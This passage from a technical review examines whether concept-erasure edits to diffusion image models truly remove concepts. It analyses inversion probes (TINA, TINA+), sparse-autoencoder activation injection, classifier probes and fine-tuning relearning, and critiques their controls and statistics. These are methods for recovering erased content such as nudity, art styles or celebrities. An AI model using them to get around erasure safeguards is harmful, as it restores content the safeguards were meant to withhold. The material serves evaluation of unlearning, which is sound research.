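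## Inverting an image of the concept to its starting noise

Most of the probes so far choose the starting noise at random, so they can miss a rare noise vector that would lead the edited model to draw a church. A tester who has a picture of a church can look for such a vector with diffusion inversion, which runs the sampling steps backwards from the picture to the noise. The tester then runs the edited model forwards from that noise and checks whether the church returns. Two research teams have used this method to argue that erasure leaves a model's visual knowledge largely intact, and benchmarks such as that of Weng and colleagues now include it.

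### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion needs a deterministic sampler. The usual choice is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which is the sampler from the previous section with κ set to 0. Rearranging its update gives the noisier latent in terms of the cleaner one:

zₜ = C₁ zₜ₋₁ + C₂ e(zₜ),

where C₁ = √(aₜ / aₜ₋₁) and C₂ = √(1 − aₜ) − √(aₜ(1 − aₜ₋₁) / aₜ₋₁).

As before, aₜ is the share of the latent's variance that is picture instead of noise, and e(zₜ) is the edited model's noise prediction. The noise schedule fixes both constants in the equation. Because zₜ appears on both sides, the tester needs the network's prediction for a latent that is still unknown. Ordinary DDIM inversion uses the prediction for the previous latent, e(zₜ₋₁), which introduces the error.

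A one-dimensional example shows how the error grows. Let C₁ = 0.97, C₂ = 0.05 and e(z) = z, and start from zₜ₋₁ = 1. The exact answer solves z = 0.97 + 0.05z, which gives 1.02105. The shortcut gives 0.97 + 0.05 = 1.02. This is 0.1% too low, and after 50 such steps the result is 5% too low. Substituting 1.02 for z on the right-hand side of the equation improves the estimate to 1.021, and repeating the substitution with 1.021 gives 1.02105.

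Real networks are less predictable than this. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) notes that DDIM sampling and its inversion are deterministic but not strictly reversible. More accurate methods, such as ReNoise, refine each step's estimate by feeding it back into the network.

### Nine erasure methods

Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise, with each image's caption as the prompt, on models edited with nine methods, including ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn and Scissorhands. The concepts were churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench (a fish), Van Gogh's style and nudity, though not every method covered all six.

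The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error, shows how closely each reconstruction matched the original. At 25 decibels the typical error is about 6% of the full brightness range, and at 30 decibels about 3%. The average PSNR was above 27 decibels for every method and concept, and a classifier recognised the concept in at least 76% of the reconstructions.

By themselves, these figures suggest that the edits removed almost nothing. But the recovered noise could be contrived, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also checked how likely that noise was.

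### How likely is the recovered noise?

Their measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the normal distribution from which the sampler draws its starting noise. For a vector z of k numbers,

NLL(z) = (k/2) log 2π + ½‖z‖².

A lower value means a higher probability density. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, k is 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384, so the first term is always about 15,056 and the score depends only on the length of the vector. For random noise, ‖z‖² averages 16,384, so the NLL averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90.

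In the paper's main example, a model edited with a method called EraseDiff, the noise recovered from images of the erased concept has an average negative log-likelihood of about 24,400, compared with about 24,900 for ordinary photographs. These averages are 13 and 18 standard deviations above the average for random noise. The recovered noise vectors are only about 7% and 10% longer than usual, but the length of random noise hardly varies in 16,384 dimensions. Fewer than one random draw in 10³⁰ would be as long as the average for images of the erased concept.

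Most of the other edited models are less extreme. For churches, the appendix tables imply a typical distance of 590 to 750 from the random average, or six to nine standard deviations.

The claim that the recovered noise is likely holds only in comparison with other inverted images. Inversion works much the same for the erased concept as for anything else, but this does not mean that random draws would land near the recovered noise.

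Even a typical score would be weak evidence about the image. A vector of zeros has the lowest possible NLL, yet Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it produces poor images, probably because the network is almost never trained on anything like it. They therefore use the score only in comparisons. A vector of ones has exactly the length expected of random noise, so it gets an ordinary score, although no random draw looks like that. Because the score depends only on the vector's length, it can't detect a picture hidden in the pattern of the noise.

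The density of the noise also differs from the density of the image it produces. Suppose a generator takes one number from a standard normal distribution and draws a church only if the number is between 0.500 and 0.501. The density at 0.5005 is 12% below the maximum, but the generator draws a church only about once in 2,800 images. If the interval were a million times narrower, the density at its centre would barely change, but the generator would almost never draw a church.

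For a smooth, reversible sampler the relation is

log p(image latent) = log p(noise) − log |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the image latent with respect to the noise. The last term measures how much the sampler stretches the space around that noise. The NLL leaves it out, so it can't reveal how often the edited model would draw a church.

### The same test on the unedited model

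To make the scores easier to interpret, Rusanovsky and colleagues computed a relative distance:

distance of the erased images' scores from random noise ÷ distance of ordinary photographs' scores from random noise.

A value near 1 means that noise for the erased concept is about as likely as noise for anything else. Successful erasure should produce a high value. The highest value in the main experiment was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD (2.43 in the appendix).

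The measure seems to use squared distances. In the paper's illustration of a value of 2.49, the two sets of scores average about 2,700 and 1,700 above random noise. The ratio of those distances is about 1.6, which squared is about 2.5. So even in the best result, the erased images are only about 1.6 times as far from random noise as ordinary photographs are.

The appendix also gives results for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are essential for interpreting the ratio.

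| Concept | PSNR, ESD | PSNR, unedited | Relative distance, ESD | Relative distance, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.8 | 28.7 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 28.9 | 29.0 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.5 | 2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Van Gogh | 27.3 | 27.6 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

A relative distance of about 2 for churches is not evidence of forgetting, since the value was the same before the edit. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a value below 1 means the edit targeted the word without making the model forget the concept. But tench scored below 1 before any edit, so the value probably depends more on the pictures than on the edit.

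The near-identical rows could mean that ESD left the model's knowledge of churches intact. Lu and colleagues read the result in a similar way, citing it among the evidence that most edits make a model avoid a concept. But the rows would also look like this if inversion worked about equally well whether or not a model contained the concept. Comparison with the unedited model can't show which explanation is right, because that model contains the concept too.

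### Many noise vectors for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several quite different noise vectors that give the same picture. They started with an unrelated photograph and found a latent that the VAE's decoder turns into that photograph. They then adjusted the latent until the decoder produced the picture of the erased concept, and inverted the adjusted latent with the diffusion model. Each photograph led to a different noise vector.

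The researchers found 1,000 starting-noise vectors for a single picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model that was supposed to have forgotten garbage trucks. They argue that full erasure is very hard, perhaps intractable, when so many vectors lead to one image. This is a good reason not to rely on blocking the vectors one at a time.

The variety of the vectors is weaker evidence of memory. It comes from the search through the VAE's decoder, which these edits leave unchanged, and the unedited model produces equally varied vectors. Finding 1,000 points in a 16,384-dimensional space also does not establish how much probability surrounds them. The vectors are also more alike than they may seem. Their average cosine similarity is 0.29, while for independent random noise it would be close to 0, with a standard deviation below 0.01.

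In this experiment the relative distances were higher for some concepts, reaching 6.57 for Van Gogh after ESD, though the distance was already 4.89 with the unedited model.

The paper's closest thing to a negative control is a picture of a church cut into small patches and shuffled. Inverting and regenerating the shuffled picture gave a PSNR of 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact church, and its NLL was higher, at 23,890 compared with 23,050. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that their analysis gives coherent results even though inversion is powerful.

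The poor reconstruction does support them. But an NLL of 23,890 is about 640 above the random average, which is an ordinary distance for intact churches in the appendix tables, so the likelihood score would not have distinguished the shuffled picture from those. A shuffled church is also much stranger than an intact one would be to a model that had learned about every building except churches.

### Inverting with an empty prompt

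A caption that names the erased concept creates another problem, because the edit may interfere with the inversion. *TINA*, a paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, avoids this by leaving the prompt empty. The prompted and unprompted predictions are then identical, so the bracket in the guidance formula is zero and the sampler uses only ε(z). ESD's training target changes only the prompted prediction, so TINA tests the unprompted one, which such an edit is least likely to alter.

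Leaving out the prompt made ordinary inversion less accurate, so TINA corrects each step. It starts from the usual estimate of zₜ and then adjusts zₜ to reduce the fixed-point loss

‖C₁ zₜ₋₁ + C₂ e(zₜ) − zₜ‖².

The loss is zero when zₜ satisfies the DDIM relation. TINA adjusts zₜ 25 times at each of 50 steps, then gives the final noise to the same edited model, again with an empty prompt. After ESD erased tench, inversion with a text prompt recovered the fish in 30% of images. TINA recovered it in 46% with too few adjustments and in 70% with all 25 per step.

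The target images came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across the edited models, TINA recovered tench in 68% to 78% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80%. The paper overstates its case by calling a successful reconstruction definitive proof that visual knowledge persists, as the same team found when it ran the method on a network that had learned nothing.

### What an untrained network can reconstruct

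*TINA+*, an extended version from August 2026, replaced the trained U-Net with one with random weights, then inverted 50 images in Van Gogh's style and 50 of a celebrity. Since this network had not been trained on either, every recovery was a false positive.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM, empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noised starting point | 28% | 60% |
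| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA recovered Van Gogh's style from 44% of images with the STEREO model and 70% with ESD, compared with 60% with the untrained network. The STEREO rate is below the untrained network's and the ESD rate is not far above it, so these results can't count as evidence that the edited models retained the style.

As an extreme example, suppose a network predicts zero noise for every input. The inversion equation becomes zₜ = C₁ zₜ₋₁, so each backward step shrinks the latent. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the final "noise" is the original picture's latent with its values scaled down to about 7%. Running the sampler forwards scales it back up and reproduces the picture, apart from small VAE errors, because the input already contained the whole picture.

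This network would also do well on the relative distance. Its noise vectors would have an NLL of about 15,100, far below that of random noise, but so would the vectors for ordinary photographs, so the ratio of the two distances would be close to 1. Together with the excellent PSNR, this ratio would suggest that the network remembered churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues' nine edited models are trained networks and do not behave like this, but the example shows that good reconstruction and a ratio near 1 can occur without any knowledge.

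### The latent-energy penalty

TINA+ adds a check that catches this kind of storage. During normal diffusion the noise gradually replaces the picture, and the squared length of the latent, which the paper calls its energy, rises towards 16,384. On the untrained network the energy fell instead. For a picture with latent z₀, the expected energy and variance at step t are

mₜ = aₜ‖z₀‖² + (1 − aₜ)k,

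vₜ = 2(1 − aₜ)²k + 4aₜ(1 − aₜ)‖z₀‖².

TINA+ calculates how many standard deviations the actual energy is from the expected one,

rₜ = (‖zₜ‖² − mₜ) / √vₜ,

and adds the penalty max(0, −rₜ − 10)² to the fixed-point loss. The penalty applies only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. This is the noised starting point in the table, and it reduced the false recoveries but did not stop them. Only the full method brought them to zero.

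The penalty uses the same information as the NLL. At the final step, where almost nothing of the picture should remain, rₜ is very nearly the number of standard deviations between the vector's NLL and the random average. The vectors in Rusanovsky and colleagues' main example would score about +13 and +18, so the penalty would not apply to them. TINA+ does not penalise high values because it targets a collapse in energy. It therefore doesn't require the recovered noise to be a typical random draw, and it cannot detect patterns in noise of normal length.

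By the earlier calculation, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6% even with no recoveries in 50 attempts. The team also designed the penalty after seeing how untrained networks fail, then tested it on the same kind of network. The result would be more convincing if the penalty also stopped kinds of false recovery that the team had not already seen.

### TINA+ on edited models

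The table gives recovery rates for three edits, with 50 target images per concept. The last column shows how UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search described earlier, did against STEREO.

| Concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | STEREO, prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 90% | 92% | 78% | 10% |
| Garbage truck | 74% | 80% | 66% | 6% |
| Parachute | 84% | 88% | 80% | 6% |
| Tench | 64% | 80% | 66% | 2% |
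| Van Gogh | 60% | 68% | 46% | 0% |

For three celebrities, the recovery rates after STEREO were 94%, 64% and 46%, while none of the five prompt-based attacks recovered any of them. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, a text-to-image model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After ESD was used to erase parachutes, ordinary prompts produced none in 50 attempts, while TINA+ recovered 42 of 50, or 84%.

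These rates are much stronger evidence than TINA's because the same procedure recovered nothing from an untrained U-Net. They show that the edited networks, including those that resist text searches, still behave like working diffusion models on pictures of the concept. A developer who has shown only that prompts fail can't conclude that the weights can no longer produce the image.

TINA+'recovery rates vary surprisingly little. Across eight edits for tench, they ranged only from 64% to 82%, while UnlearnDiffAtk's ranged from 2% to 100%. All eight edits may have left similar visual knowledge behind, or TINA+ may depend mostly on abilities that every trained image model has. The results also show that the model can reproduce particular pictures, whereas textual inversion at least has to produce the concept from fresh noise.

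The team also looked for signs of the concept inside the network. It inverted pictures of four object classes, and the internal activations formed a separate cluster for each class, although the noise vectors did not. However, each class went through a different ESD model, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the four models. The team could have checked this by running all the noise vectors through each model.

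Failed reconstructions are also hard to interpret. In the failures that *TINA* shows for STEREO and Van Gogh, the composition returns without the brushwork. *TINA* suggests that STEREO may have disturbed the model's representation of the style. But any inaccurate reconstruction can easily lose fine texture, and STEREO damages unrelated concepts more than most edits do. If the same model also lost the brushwork when inverting paintings by other artists, we could infer little about Van Gogh from these failures. With 50 images per edit, the gap between STEREO's 46% and ESD's 60% could also be due to chance.

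### A trained model that lacks only the concept

An untrained network has no information about what a church looks like, but it also can't detect an edge or distinguish a picture from noise. The energy penalty stops it because its latents don't behave like those of a diffusion model. But a model trained on everything except churches could remove noise from stone walls, windows and sky, and its latents would probably gain energy normally even when it was given a church. The penalty might then never apply, and the model might reproduce the church.

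The closest evidence comes from *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which used a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. With deterministic inversion, the model could reconstruct human faces, churches and even astronomical images. The average distance between two noise vectors was 609.9 for church images and 607.4 for dog images. Since the vectors were almost perpendicular, their lengths must also have differed by only about half a percent between the two groups, so an energy test would barely have distinguished the groups.

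This model worked directly on pixels, and Zhu and colleagues didn't use TINA+, so their experiment can't give a false-positive rate for Stable Diffusion. It does show that a trained model can start from noise of normal length and reconstruct a kind of image it never saw in training.

Some of their other results suggest better checks. A linear classifier could distinguish the noise vectors for churches from those for dogs with 99% accuracy, so the vectors' pattern contained information that their length did not. With more random sampling, reconstructed human faces began to turn into dogs. A tester could add small amounts of noise to see whether a recovered church remains a church. Testing an edited model this way would also require a comparison, because an edit that only makes the model avoid churches might also push the sampler away from them.

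The best control would be to run TINA+ with the same pictures on a reference model trained without the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the photograph-only model in *Opt-In Art* would be a reasonable candidate. *TINA* switched from tench to parachutes for its transformer experiment because PixArt couldn't draw a tench, but inverting tench pictures with the unedited PixArt would have been a useful partial test. A failed inversion would suggest that the probe needs more than general drawing ability, but a successful one would be ambiguous because PixArt may have learned what a tench looks like without being able to draw one.

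The easier control suggested for textual inversion, running the probe on something the edited model never learned, would work here too. If TINA+ recovered a film character newer than the training data about as often as it recovered churches after STEREO, the 78% recovery rate for churches would be little evidence that the model had retained the concept.

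## Restoring the concept by changing internal activations

Diffusion inversion needs a new search for every picture. A tester who can modify the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, can instead apply the same small change for every prompt and starting noise. If a model edited to forget cats then generates cats again, the layers after the change can still turn a signal for "cat" into a picture of one.

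The obvious source of the signal is the original model, which can generate cats. A recovery could therefore mean either that the edit had only blocked the signal or that the signal supplied something the edited model lacked.

### Splitting activations into features

At each position in the half-formed picture, a layer of the U-Net produces a vector of hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this vector h as a weighted sum of learned feature vectors,

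h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ,

where most of the weights s are zero. Its encoder computes the weights, and its decoder adds up the features. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent something a person can name.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion. They generated a pig and a bunny from the same starting noise, then ran the bunny prompt again while removing some of the bunny's features and adding some of the pig's. The result looked like a mix of the two animals. Nobody had edited this model to forget pigs, and the prompt didn't mention one. Adding features can therefore put an object into a picture even when the model has no suppressed concept to restore.

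### The five stages of SAE-Audit

Shi and colleagues built SAE-Audit, a probe for edited models, from the same kind of features. They start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on a busy city sidewalk. For a given starting noise, they keep a pair only if the original model draws a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the edited model draws no cat for the cat prompt.

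Next they choose the three places in the U-Net, out of 38, where the original model's activations differ most between the two prompts. They try two ranking rules. The consistency rule divides the average difference by how much the difference varies across prompts and seeds. The size rule divides the average difference by the size of the activations under the dog prompt.

In the third stage, they train a sparse autoencoder at each chosen place, using only the original model's activations. This gives them a fixed set of features for comparing the two models.

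The fourth stage looks for features that respond to cats in the original model but not in the edited one. For each feature, let m be the average difference in its weight between cat and dog prompts in the original model, sd the standard deviation of that difference, and m′ the average difference in the edited model. Then

specificity A = |m| / sd,

persistence R = m′ / m, cut off at 0 and 1,

and the score is A(1 − R). Suppose m is 2.0 and sd is 0.5, so that A is 4. If the edited model's difference is only 0.3, R is 0.15 and the feature scores 3.4. If it is 1.8, R is 0.9 and the feature scores 0.4. Shi and colleagues keep the ten highest-scoring features at each place.

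In the last stage, they add the original model's signal for these 30 features to the edited model's activations, at every position and every sampling step:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v combines the chosen features, weighted by their values of m, and α sets the strength. They choose α on one set of scenes and test on another. As a negative control, they assign the same values to other features picked at random and inject the resulting direction at the same α.

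The persistence score has a weakness because Shi and colleagues measured it while each model was generating its own image. The original model's latent contained a cat, while the edited model's might have contained an empty street, so a feature could seem suppressed only because the image had no cat. For cats erased with UCE, they also measured the features while giving both models identical latents. The 30 features they had originally chosen still responded weakly in the edited model, but only eight of them would have been chosen using the new measurements. They have not generated images with the features that the new measurements would select.

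### Results for 67 combinations of concept and edit

The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts, for 78 combinations. Shi and colleagues dropped 11 of them, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept so often that too few test cases remained. They counted a concept as recovered only if the real signal had a 20-point margin over the random control, as in the noise probe, and a paired statistical test also favoured the real signal.

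The table gives average recovery rates under the size rule. The overall column also includes five combinations for nudity.

| Injected signal | All 67 | Objects | Art styles | Characters and logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% |
| Dense direction | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% |
| Features of another concept | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

The last two rows show that disturbing the network is rarely enough to restore a concept, and that the direction of the disturbance matters. Shi and colleagues recovered 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for art styles and copyrighted characters or logos, counting a concept as recovered if either ranking rule worked.

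Those counts are optimistic. The consistency rule alone recovered 22 of the 67 combinations, with an average rate of 21%, and the size rule recovered 37. Shi and colleagues ran most of the size-rule tests after seeing the consistency rule's results on the same test scenes, and feedback from test images also influenced how they computed the signal. They describe all the results as exploratory. Each concept's test images also came from a single family of scenes, such as close-ups for cats.

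Success on most of these edits is also less surprising than it looks, because five of the six methods, as Shi and colleagues used them, changed only cross-attention layers. The rest of the U-Net kept its original weights, so it is very unlikely to have lost its response to the original model's signals. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) similarly points out that, in networks that predict an input's attributes, an edit that leaves the encoder fixed necessarily preserves the encoder's representation.

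ESD-u is a more informative case because it changes those other layers instead. The two object combinations that resisted injection were cats and fire hydrants erased with ESD-u. Even so, the size rule recovered five of ESD-u's 13 concepts, including trucks in 79% of images.

### Dense directions and failed injections

The dense direction in the table is the full average difference between the original model's activations for the two prompts, computed without an autoencoder and scaled to the same size as SAE-Audit's sparse signal. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the dense direction met the 20-point margin in nine of 14 combinations, and the sparse signal met it in none. After ESD-u had erased Monet, the detector gave a positive result for 88% of images made with the dense direction and 0% of those made with the sparse signal. A style may involve too many features for ten per place to capture.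 However, many of the dense direction's images had the brushwork without the composition, so its advantage partly depends on whether brushwork alone counts as the style.

An injection may also fail because the tester chose the wrong places. For Van Gogh after ESD-x, Shi and colleagues went further and copied the original model's complete activations into the edited model at the three places picked by the consistency rule, at every step. The style still didn't return. But textual inversion brought it back in every test image from the same edited model, so the style was not gone even though the injection had failed.

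### New scenes, human raters and a newer model

Shi and colleagues also ran two smaller tests with new images. They fixed the probe before generating any of the images and asked people to rate a sample. In two of the three columns, the results are much weaker than the 40% average suggests.

| Condition | Cat after UCE, detector | Cat after UCE, human raters | Spaniel on FLUX, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
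| Original model | 21 of 48 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 48 |
| Edited model, no injection | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 48 |
| Random direction | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 48 |
| SAE-Audit | 7 of 48 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 48 |

For the first column, they rebuilt the cat experiment from public weights and used six new kinds of scene. Seven positives against none is unlikely to be chance, but the 14.6% rate falls short of their 20-point margin. The same combination reached 76% in the main study under the better rule. Part of the drop comes from counting every image, including those for prompts where the original model had no clear success either. But seven is only a third of the original model's 21, and an injection that works on close-ups may do worse when the cat is part of a larger scene.

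The human ratings are the best evidence that the injection can produce a recognisable cat. An image counted only if at least two of three raters accepted the cat, the other things in the prompt and their arrangement. Raters recognised a cat in 18 of the original model's 20 images, whereas the detector passed fewer than half of that model's images in the first test. If the two samples are comparable, the detector's strict cutoff rejects many images that do show a cat. The ratings cover only one concept and one edit, so they don't show whether the injection works for the other 66 combinations.

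The last column comes from FLUX.1-schnell, a newer open model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Shi and colleagues erased English springer spaniels from it with a method called Double Projections. The edited model still drew some spaniels before any injection, and the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance. The detector's average score was slightly higher with the signal (0.142) than with the random direction (0.107). That may be a small real effect, but it is weak evidence that the signal brought spaniels back.

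The edited model can draw cats more often than the weak cat result suggests, because the result depends on which features are changed. On the same 48 test cases, Shi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing features while keeping the strength and size of the change fixed. Features chosen by their own score gave 8 positives. Features chosen by the method in SAeUron, an erasure technique that also changes autoencoder features, gave 21, as many as the original model gave without any edit.

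### Texture mistaken for recovery

Some of the highest recovery rates in the main study come from the least convincing pictures. Under the size rule, the detector found a bicycle in 100% of images for all five edits tested. The prompts also included a person, however. A detector found a person in at least 99% of images from the original and edited models, but in only 1% after the injection, because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture.

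The results for Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots, depend heavily on the detector's list of possible answers. After ESD-x, the injection seemed to recover his style in 94% of images. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the list, that rate fell to 19%, while the original model's rate fell only from 88% to 75%. After UCE, the same addition lowered the recovery rate from 78% to 22%, while the original model's rate stayed at 89%. A developer might still object to the dots, but most of these images are evidence that the injection recovered a texture, not Seurat's style as a whole.

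For cats, some injections covered the picture in fur, or put an eye and a nose at its edge, without producing an animal. The detector's score for these images rose from 0 to between 0.1 and 0.2, below the cutoff of 0.25, so the strict count left them out. A lower cutoff would have counted some of them as cats, and an average score includes them all.

Shi and colleagues tried to catch such cases by using CLIP to check whether the rest of the scene was still there. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 passed, including all five for Seurat, so the check can detect a missing person but can't distinguish Seurat's style from generic dots.

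Strong changes to features can also damage a picture. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied methods that use features to erase objects rather than restore them. One such method, SAeUron, multiplies an object's features by negative numbers while the image forms. An automatic checker flagged artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% without intervention. The share fell to 16.3% when Cassano and colleagues used the features only to locate the object, then replaced the activations in those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same picture.

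Automatic checks may miss much of this damage. For a related method, SAEmnesia, most human raters saw artefacts in 90.7% of sampled images, but the automatic checker flagged only 39.5%.

SAE-Audit seems to push activations less far than SAeUron does. On average, 0.4% of SAE-Audit's values fell outside the edited model's normal range, while Cassano and colleagues found 27.6% outside the range for SAeUron at a typical strength. But the two teams define the range differently, and Shi and colleagues did not run this check on the injections that produced the bicycle frames.

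### Uncovering the concept or supplying it

Prompts that don't ask for a concept give the clearest evidence that the signal can supply it. Shi and colleagues applied an early version of their cat signal to 40 dog prompts in the model from which ESD-x had erased cats. The detector found a cat in 29 of the 40 images, compared with 2 without the injection and 3 with a random direction. On 40 truck prompts, the signal added cats to 5 images. So when a cat prompt produces a cat, the injection may have added it regardless of the word "cat", rather than restoring the link between the word and the image.

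The autoencoder itself can carry information from the original model. In an early version of the probe, Shi and colleagues passed the activations of the UCE-edited model through the autoencoder and back without adding any cat signal, and cats returned in 16% to 34% of images. The autoencoder had learned only from the original model, so its imperfect copies may have pulled the activations back towards what that model would have produced. The main version of the probe avoids this by leaving unchanged the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

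But the injected vector is the same at every position in the picture, so it can't specify where the ears go or how the legs attach. When raters see a complete cat in the right setting, the edited model must have produced that arrangement itself. This argument doesn't apply to a field of fur or dots, where there is nothing to arrange.

Research on language models gives another reason for caution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a change to activations can work through a route the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the next layer reads only the second. The output is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "dog", so the network can't be using this layer to distinguish them. If an experimenter copies the cat's value along the diagonal direction into the dog's output, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). This changes the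 second number, so the network may now behave as if it had read "cat".

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that changing internal activations can open a dormant route while the activations keep a natural size, so checking that they stay within their normal range may not reveal that this has happened. For erasure, this mainly undermines claims about where the edit blocked the concept, because an edited model that draws a proper cat by an unusual route can still draw a cat.

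The usual control, a reference model trained without the concept, is awkward to use here. Separately trained networks arrange their features differently, so a cat direction taken from one would probably not correspond to anything meaningful in the other. If the injection failed in the reference model, that mismatch alone could explain the failure.

A better control would use something the original model has never seen, such as a new toy. The tester would fine-tune a copy of the model on pictures of the toy, derive the toy's direction from that copy and inject it into the original. The two models would arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only the copy would have learned the toy. If the original drew the toy, the injected direction must be able to supply a concept the model never learned, and a cat recovered this way would be weaker evidence that the model had kept the concept.

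### The same problem in image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran a similar test on networks that label images. They applied 12 unlearning methods to a classifier so that it would stop recognising one class, such as birds. They then showed the original and edited classifiers the same picture of a bird and changed the edited one's bird features according to

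new value = edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value).

If a feature is 1.0 in the original classifier and 0.2 in the edited one, the probe raises it to 8.2, far above the original value. The probe also takes its signal from the same picture the classifier has to label.

Most of the edited classifiers recognised birds again, several of them in 100% of pictures. But one of the 12 methods started again from the pretrained network and trained it without any birds, and the probe still "restored" birds in 95.7% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to what the network had learned about birds in pretraining, but amplifying the signal tenfold might also force the classifier to answer "bird". Either way, 100% for an edited classifier is hardly different from the rate for one that had no birds in its final training, so the high figures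 can't show what the unlearning methods left behind.

EU-K, the method that resets some of the layers, scored 0% at every layer tested, and Jang and colleagues count this as effective deletion. It might be, but the reset layers may no longer be able to use features taken from the original network. They could check by injecting the features of a class that the reset classifier still recognises, such as dogs, into pictures of something else. If the classifier doesn't label those pictures as dogs, its 0% for birds doesn't show whether it has forgotten them.

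## Relearning the concept by fine-tuning

Most of the tests so far leave the edited weights unchanged and check whether the model can produce the concept now. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any churches that appear afterwards come from a different model. It measures how many training steps or example pictures, or how much computing time, somebody needs to regain the concept. This matters for any model with public weights, because people routinely download such models and fine-tune them. But training can also teach a model concepts it never had, which makes a recovery harder to interpret.

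### Reverse guidance and personalisation

Liu and Zhang (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025) used two kinds of fine-tuning to bring erased concepts back. The first version of their study covers two erasure methods, ESD and UCE, and a later version covers six. The figures here come from the first version, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten object classes and the styles of five artists.

The first probe, reverse-guided fine-tuning, turns ESD's training objective around. With the sign in front of the bracket changed back, the target becomes

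ε″(z, c) ← ε(z) + η (ε(z, c) − ε(z)),

where ε″ is the retrained model's prediction. Like ESD, the probe needs no photographs. Liu and Zhang trained the U-Net's attention layers in this way for about 200 steps.

What a recovery proves depends on which network supplies the predictions. If the original model does, it is teaching the edited model about churches, much as the injected activations did. Liu and Zhang describe the probe as using noise-prediction signals within the erased model, which would be a cleaner test. But in an ideal ESD edit the bracket already points away from churches, so the plus sign would push the model further away. Applying ESD's own rule a second time, with the minus sign and η = 1, would work:

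ε(z) − (ε′(z, c) − ε(z)) = ε(z, c).

The result is the original model's prediction, computed entirely from the edited model. If this version recovers the concept, the concept could not have come from a teacher model that still retained it.

The second probe is few-shot personalisation with DreamBooth, a common way to teach an image generator a particular person or object. It trains on a few example pictures of the concept, plus ordinary pictures of the same general class so that the model doesn't lose its wider knowledge. The training loss is

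loss = error on the examples + λ × error on the class pictures.

Liu and Zhang set λ to 1 and trained the U-Net, and optionally the text encoder, for 500 steps at a tenth of the first probe's learning rate. (Textual inversion also uses example pictures, but it trains only a word vector.)

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten classes. The unedited model scored 74.9%.

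| Edit | Before fine-tuning | Reverse-guided | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. After UCE, reverse-guided fine-tuning raised the rate for churches to 76.0%, but only to 4.5% for tench. Personalisation on golf balls lowered their rate from 68.5% to 15.0%. Training on pictures of an object can evidently make a model worse at drawing it on request, so a low rate after this probe is poor evidence of forgetting.

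For art styles, reverse guidance raised the average CLIP similarity for ESD models from 0.093 to 0.217, close to the unedited model's 0.219. Personalisation gave 0.971 for Caravaggio. An ordinary CLIP comparison of a picture and a matching description gives about 0.3, so the 0.971 probably reflects a different measure or an error.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits leave the model's underlying ability to generate the concept largely intact. The personalisation results alone can't establish this, because the model could have learned what the concept looks like from the examples.

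### Concepts that return without being shown

Fine-tuning on pictures that don't contain the concept avoids this problem. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods this way and called the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". In one test, they erased 100 celebrities at once, then fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on about 40 pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses. Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps, and for most methods they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices added to them.

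The table shows how often detectors recognised the erased celebrities and objects in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDD, SalUn and EraseDiff are other erasure methods that fine-tune the model.

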